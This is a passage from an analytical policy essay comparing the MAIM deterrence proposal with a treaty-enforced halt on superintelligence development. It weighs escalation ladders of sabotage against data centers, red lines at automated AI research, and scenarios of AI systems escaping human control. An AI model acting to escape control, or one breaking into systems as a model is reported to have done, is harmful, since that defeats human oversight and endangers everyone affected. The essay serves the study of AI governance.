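Leaders also test threats that ought to deter them. Iran kept enriching uranium for years while Israel and the United States warned that they might attack, and it was attacked twice in nine months. The Cold War threats were also tested, in Berlin and Cuba, and the Soviet threat of 1969 led China to put its nuclear forces on alert, though no bombs fell. A crisis of that kind carries some risk of war even if nobody strikes.

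The reply is stronger if it compares the threat with what governments would do without it. Israel needed no treaty to bomb Iraq or Syria, and a president who feared extinction might bomb a data center whether or not he had signed anything. A clear threat would halve the nuclear risk if it deterred enough cheating to cut the number of strikes in twenty years from four to two, but would double the risk if the legal cover it gave attackers raised the number from one to two. Which is more likely depends on the rules, and Article XII as written requires very little of an attacker.

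## Mutual sabotage without a treaty, compared with an enforced halt

Governments could threaten each other's AI projects without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that they probably would. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state would not try to build superintelligence alone because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

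MAIM and an enforced halt both rely on threats to data centers. In an enforced halt, the threat protects a rule that states have already accepted. Under MAIM, the threat comes first, and MAIM's supporters hope that rules will follow.

### Why a rival's project looks like a threat to survival

Suppose an American company is close to building a superintelligence. If the superintelligence obeys its makers, the United States might use it to invent weapons that disable China's nuclear forces. If it escapes control, it endangers everyone, including China. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. Hendrycks and Khoja add that no American promise to use a superintelligence peacefully would reassure Russia.

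A rival would have to act before the AGI project finished. The victim of a nuclear attack can still retaliate, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not, because the winner would dominate it in every field.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would gain such a lead. Progress had been gradual, and they put China only about six months behind. China could also steal the finished model, and well-protected nuclear forces might still deter a country that had such a model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very fast once AI systems did the research themselves. A six-month lead matters much more if each month brings years of ordinary progress.

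A government that fears conquest could restore the balance by stealing its rival's model. If it instead fears losing control of AI, theft would make things worse, because two countries would then be running the dangerous system. MAIM treats both fears as reasons for sabotage, while the MIRI draft is mainly about loss of control.

The 2026 essay *We're all going to die?* describes the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied this problem before MAIM existed. Sears wrote that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not they recognize it. He also argued that treating shared dangers as matters of national security can make them worse. MAIM runs that risk because it has each government respond to a shared danger by preparing to attack the others.

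### From spying to air strikes

MAIM's escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe measures, starts with espionage. A government that did not like what its spies found could secretly corrupt a training run. It could then launch an open cyberattack, and after that physically attack data centers or their power supply. The final step is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious. It also lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think early sabotage can even show what a state will not tolerate when talks have failed to make that clear.

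*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 essay by Delaney, lists what China might do to the United States. China could hack data centers, secretly hire American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles. The most extreme options are nuclear, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the measures later in this list than the earlier ones.

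If hacking failed, China would have few ways to hit a data center in Virginia without appearing to start a nuclear war. According to Delaney, its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles do not seem to allow a strike that Americans would know was non-nuclear. The United States can send conventional bombs or cruise missiles into China from aircraft and submarines. The American threat of a conventional strike is therefore easier to believe, even though MAIM is supposed to be mutual.

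### Leaving data centers exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their red lines and likely responses in advance. Besides the restraint on hardening described earlier, they recommend that states check on each other by, for example, verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. Minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

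Delaney draws two further recommendations mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Companies would build data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and, if they had to, stop it by hacking rather than bombing.

Asking a company that may hold the world's most dangerous software to keep its security weak is risky, because criminal hackers could use the same weaknesses as Chinese intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping powerful AI away from terrorists, but a model that is easy for China to steal will be easier for terrorists to steal too. Inspections would be a safer way to reassure a rival, but they require much more cooperation.

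In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the American MAIM advocates Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also describe it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. Chinese officials reading this might wonder whether the United States meant to leave its own projects open to sabotage.

### A red line close to the danger

MAIM's main red line is fully automated AI research, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most likely way for one state to gain dominance and a plausible way for everyone to lose control. A state could keep improving its AI in other ways without crossing the line.

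In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, since a recursion might take only days or weeks to reach superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years.

Whether the 75-day response in the earlier example would be fast enough depends on how long the recursion lasts. Other governments would have more than three months to spare if it lasted six months, but a three-week recursion would be over before they noticed it. Nobody has seen a recursion, so a government relying on the longer estimate would be risking its security on a forecast.

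Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example, in which Russia does not know exactly which flights would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft but would probably fly more aggressively if it expected no response.

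These are good examples of ambiguity working, but the people involved can tell when a blackout or an incursion has happened. Automated research, by contrast, would happen inside a company already using AI to write much of its code, so rivals would have to judge how much of the work people still did. That is hard to learn through spies, as Arnold argues.

Inspectors could help, but Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they cannot see the violation that would justify sabotage. They could instead threaten projects that are not clearly dangerous, or other industries altogether. That would look like blackmail to the target, which might not trust the resulting arrangement.

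Hendrycks and Khoja would start with vague red lines and refine them through talks. They accept that transparency could later support earlier red lines, with more margin for error. If governments drew those lines at chips and data centers, as Abecassis suggests, and could inspect each other, MAIM would have most of the mechanisms of a halt.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, since developers can go back to a saved copy or turn off the power before an attack on their hardware spreads. He has taken part in exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players commonly sabotage each other's projects, and this slows AI development. He had not seen an exercise in which spying, hacking or even air strikes ended development.

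Exercises show only what players think would happen, and he admits that his sample is small. But the result is easy to imagine. If sabotage destroyed a third of each country's work, a two-year project would take three years, and neither government would have much reason to give up.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the research organization RAND, raised other doubts about the threat. Mazarr restates several of them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that finished its superintelligence first could also prevent the attack meant to stop it, so the threat gives states a reason to finish sooner.

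An estimate of hundreds of targets may be too high. To stop one training run, a rival would need to hit only the sites involved, and frontier data centers are large and hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for AI hardware is fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years. Keeping a whole country from trying again would require hitting more targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because it would discourage the riskiest methods. They hope it would delay a dangerous race for some years, until states could move to a system they could verify. The delay would be valuable if governments used it to make that move, but they might equally use it to protect their data centers.

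In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Iran still has no bomb, which supports their case for delay, but the comparison now looks worse for them. Iran was attacked again within months, and inspectors have lost track of its uranium, whereas MAIM's later stages depend on states becoming more open with each other.

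### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM was chosen to recall mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, others can see it coming, and they know who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive and would probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this in advance.

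MAIM lacks several of these features and leaves others in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge it by the model of MAD. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds. A saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. Repeated training failures may also discourage a company even if it never learns who caused them.

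That answers two of the seven points fairly well, but it does not help a government that cannot see the project or doubts that sabotage will work. Two of the remaining differences favor a threat against AI less than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A nuclear weapon stays in its silo while diplomats negotiate, but an AI that escaped control would keep acting. Leaders in both countries would also have to understand MAIM before it could restrain them. *We're all going to die?* raises a further doubt about any use of nuclear theory here, because deterrence requires someone who can be hurt and it is unclear how anyone would deter an AI.

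Wildeford and Delaney argue more convincingly that deterrence could also prevent sabotage. The United States could threaten severe retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, and in 2018 it left open a nuclear response to some major non-nuclear attacks. If China feared retaliation more than American superintelligence, it would not attack, and MAIM would fail even if neither side made a mistake.

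Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes would change as officials understood what was at stake. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defense, whereas Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But it took two atomic bombings and years of crises to make it sound normal. If a threat becomes credible only after a disaster, it would come too late for people who fear the first disaster will leave no chance to recover.

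Defenders of MAIM also say that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM created these dangers, but a government that adopts it will build better tools for sabotage and watch its rivals for a reason to use them. Rehman and colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

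### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney's December essay puts a number on whether MAIM would happen. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China is the saboteur, and gives his confidence in three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70 percent). This means either that the Communist Party falls or that China is no longer a great power.
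2. If China expects this, it acts against American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both of these are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

He multiplies them:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about 25 percent. He describes this as the chance that the pressures behind MAIM slow AI by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer.

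Delaney's calculation does not require the premises to be independent, although he calls them "largely independent". His second figure is the chance that the second premise is true if the first is, and his third is the chance that the third is true if the first two are. Multiplying the three figures therefore gives the chance that all three premises are true, however closely they are connected. Independence would matter if he had estimated each premise by itself, because the chance of all three could then be anything from zero to 60 percent, depending on how the premises were related.

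One reader who commented on the essay thinks the premises are highly correlated, because China would probably keep up cyberattacks only if they were working. That reader puts the probabilities at 90, 95 and 70 percent, for a combined probability of about 60 percent, but this includes milder sabotage, and the reader thinks China would probably avoid direct strikes. Another reader finds even Delaney's 70 percent too high, because aging party officials might find talk of superintelligence outlandish and Chinese technology companies would always be ready to reassure them by claiming to be close behind.

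The 25 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Delaney's definitions. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay would be at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that China also persuades the United States to back down. Neither figure includes the case where the United States never races because it expects sabotage, although Delaney mentions this possibility and it would be the best result for MAIM's supporters.

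Governments have paid more attention to AI since he wrote. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the head of the US National Security Agency said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration later used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models. *We're all going to die?* reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. These events make sabotage easier to imagine, but fear of American hackers is still much less serious than fear that China will cease to be a great power.

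### The two proposals side by side

The table compares MAIM with the version of an enforced halt in the MIRI draft.

| | MAIM | Enforced halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who may threaten | Any state able to sabotage a rival | Any party to the agreement |
| What triggers action | A bid for dominance, especially through fully automated AI research | Credible evidence of a banned project, including training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
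| How early the line is | Late, when AI can already replace its researchers | Early, at chips, training runs and some research |
| Legal basis | A claim of self-defense | Consent among parties, and a disputed claim of self-defense against others |
| Inspections | Negotiated later, with espionage until then | Monitoring of declared chips, and inspections of suspect sites if the Council agrees |
| What compliance costs | Giving up a solo bid for superintelligence and leaving projects exposed | Giving up frontier training and some research, and accepting monitors |
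| End state | A balance of power while states seek a system they can verify | No superintelligence until governments judge it safe |

MAIM's main advantage over an enforced halt is that governments would have to do less to start it. The United States and China almost certainly spy on each other's laboratories already, and neither would have to close an AI company or persuade a legislature to ratify a treaty. States could also keep earning money from better AI as long as they stayed away from the red line.

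The halt gives states more time to notice a violation, and a state that has agreed to the limits cannot easily claim ignorance of them. It also protects against a danger that MAIM handles poorly. If the United States and China advanced at the same speed, neither would dominate the other, but both could lose control of what they had built. Delaney describes MAIM's hopeful outcome as slow, joint progress toward superintelligence under a continuing threat of sabotage. *Persuasion*'s article argues for a ban because no technical method for keeping such systems under control is in sight. Anyone who accepts that premise would still consider a balanced race dangerous.

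Russia would also be in a very different position under MAIM than under an enforced halt. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state with a weak AI program might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' programs nor steal from them. Under MAIM, Russia would have to trust that the United States and China were holding back from the AI projects MAIM is meant to deter. A halt that stopped both countries would remove much of Russia's reason to attack, provided Russian inspectors or spies could confirm it.

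### Does RAND's cost argument also defeat a halt?

Rehman and colleagues think that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence, because the state would lose its AI program whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged. It might as well carry on and hope to keep the program.

The earlier formula shows why this is a serious objection. A threat deters cheating only if q, the chance of being stopped, exceeds G / (G + L). If sabotage leaves a cheater no worse off than obeying would have, the loss L is zero and q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If the gain G is 45 and L is only 5, q would have to exceed 0.90.

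The objection overstates what a state must give up under MAIM. A country that avoided fully automated research would keep its data centers and its ordinary AI business, while one that pursued it might lose both in a missile strike. The objection is much stronger against the milder measures on the escalation ladder. A hacker who ruins one training run leaves the company with its chips, its staff and a saved copy of the model. So if RAND is right, MAIM can't deter anyone without the threat of its most dangerous measures.

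A halt gives a state something in return for stopping, because its rivals stop too. That benefit counts against the argument, even though a halt would seem more exposed to it by making the state give up more. Suppose a state that obeys sees a 2 percent chance that a rival secretly finishes first, and values that outcome at −200. Obeying is then worth −4. If the state cheats and succeeds, it gains 45. If others bomb its data center, it loses 25, and its rivals may also restart their programs. If that raises the chance of a rival finishing first to 30 percent, the state loses another 60, for a total loss of 85.

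Cheating is then worth 45(1 − q) − 85q, which is worse than obeying when q is above about 0.38. If the rivals kept obeying after the strike, that threshold would rise to about 0.66. Breaking up the halt would therefore be a powerful penalty, but imposing it would restart the race the halt was meant to prevent. Cutting off access to supervised chips, as in the earlier example, would also penalize cheating, without restarting the race.

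RAND's argument applies again if a government believes that its rivals have not really stopped. Obeying would then no longer protect it, because it would face their superintelligence either way. A non-party that thought AI posed no danger would also see the halt as pure loss. Good inspections would help with the first government but not the second. Only a high chance of failure or a large loss would deter the second.

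MAIM could gain the same protection if both sides stopped at the red line. But it has no fixed arrangement for showing that they had stopped, so each side would have to rely on its spies. RAND's objection is weaker when each side can check that its rival has stopped, and a treaty is useful here mainly because it can make such checks possible.

### From sabotage to a halt, or to bunkers

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could lead to such a treaty. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, or would rush to build verification tools without a strong reason, which mutual threats would provide. After enough failed training runs, both governments might prefer inspections to continued sabotage, and they could enforce an agreement with the tools they had already built for MAIM.

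Cold War history offers some support. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct telegraph line and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they agreed to restrict their defenses, which left each country exposed to the other's missiles. Under MAIM, countries would similarly leave their data centers exposed to attack. But each Cold War power could accept leaving its cities exposed because it had weapons that would survive an attack, while an exposed AI project has no such backup.

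Each government would also be tempted to harden its own projects against sabotage while its rival's stayed vulnerable. Suppose it values both sides staying exposed at 3 and both hardening at 2. It gets 4 if it alone hardens and 1 if it alone stays exposed. Hardening is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that neither hardened. Inspections or a penalty for building bunkers could change this. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data center. The threat would have to begin before the bunker was finished.

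Some of MAIM's critics would give governments the opposite advice. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but note that it keeps an American victory possible. Delaney later lists hardened data centers and training spread over several sites among the policies for people who prefer an American race over MAIM.

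Mazarr's much less aggressive alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium," would begin with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience and likewise do not try to restrict the pace of AI.

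Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would need testing and new weapons would need factories, so he argues that no single moment would let one country defeat the rest. If he is right, threatening war over a red line would be reckless. When he wrote, he thought neither Washington nor Beijing yet expected such a decisive moment. His plan is weaker against an AI that escapes human control, because a promise between governments would not bind the AI and a society could prepare only for attacks it had imagined.

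His plan could also make a later halt harder to enforce. To protect American AI from a first strike, he would hide and disperse parts of it, harden the rest and defend it against attack. If China did the same, the two countries might fear each other less for a while. But if they later decided to halt, inspectors would have to find chips that each government had spent years hiding, and a threat to bomb the data centers would be harder to carry out.

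Falling training costs would add to the difficulty. A commenter on Delaney's essay calculates that if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $4 million in five years. The commenter expects low-level sabotage to work for a few years, then fail as secret training becomes cheap or better security keeps hackers out, leading to a fast, secret race. Governments hoping to turn MAIM into a halt would have to agree on inspections within those few years, while the important projects were still large enough to find.
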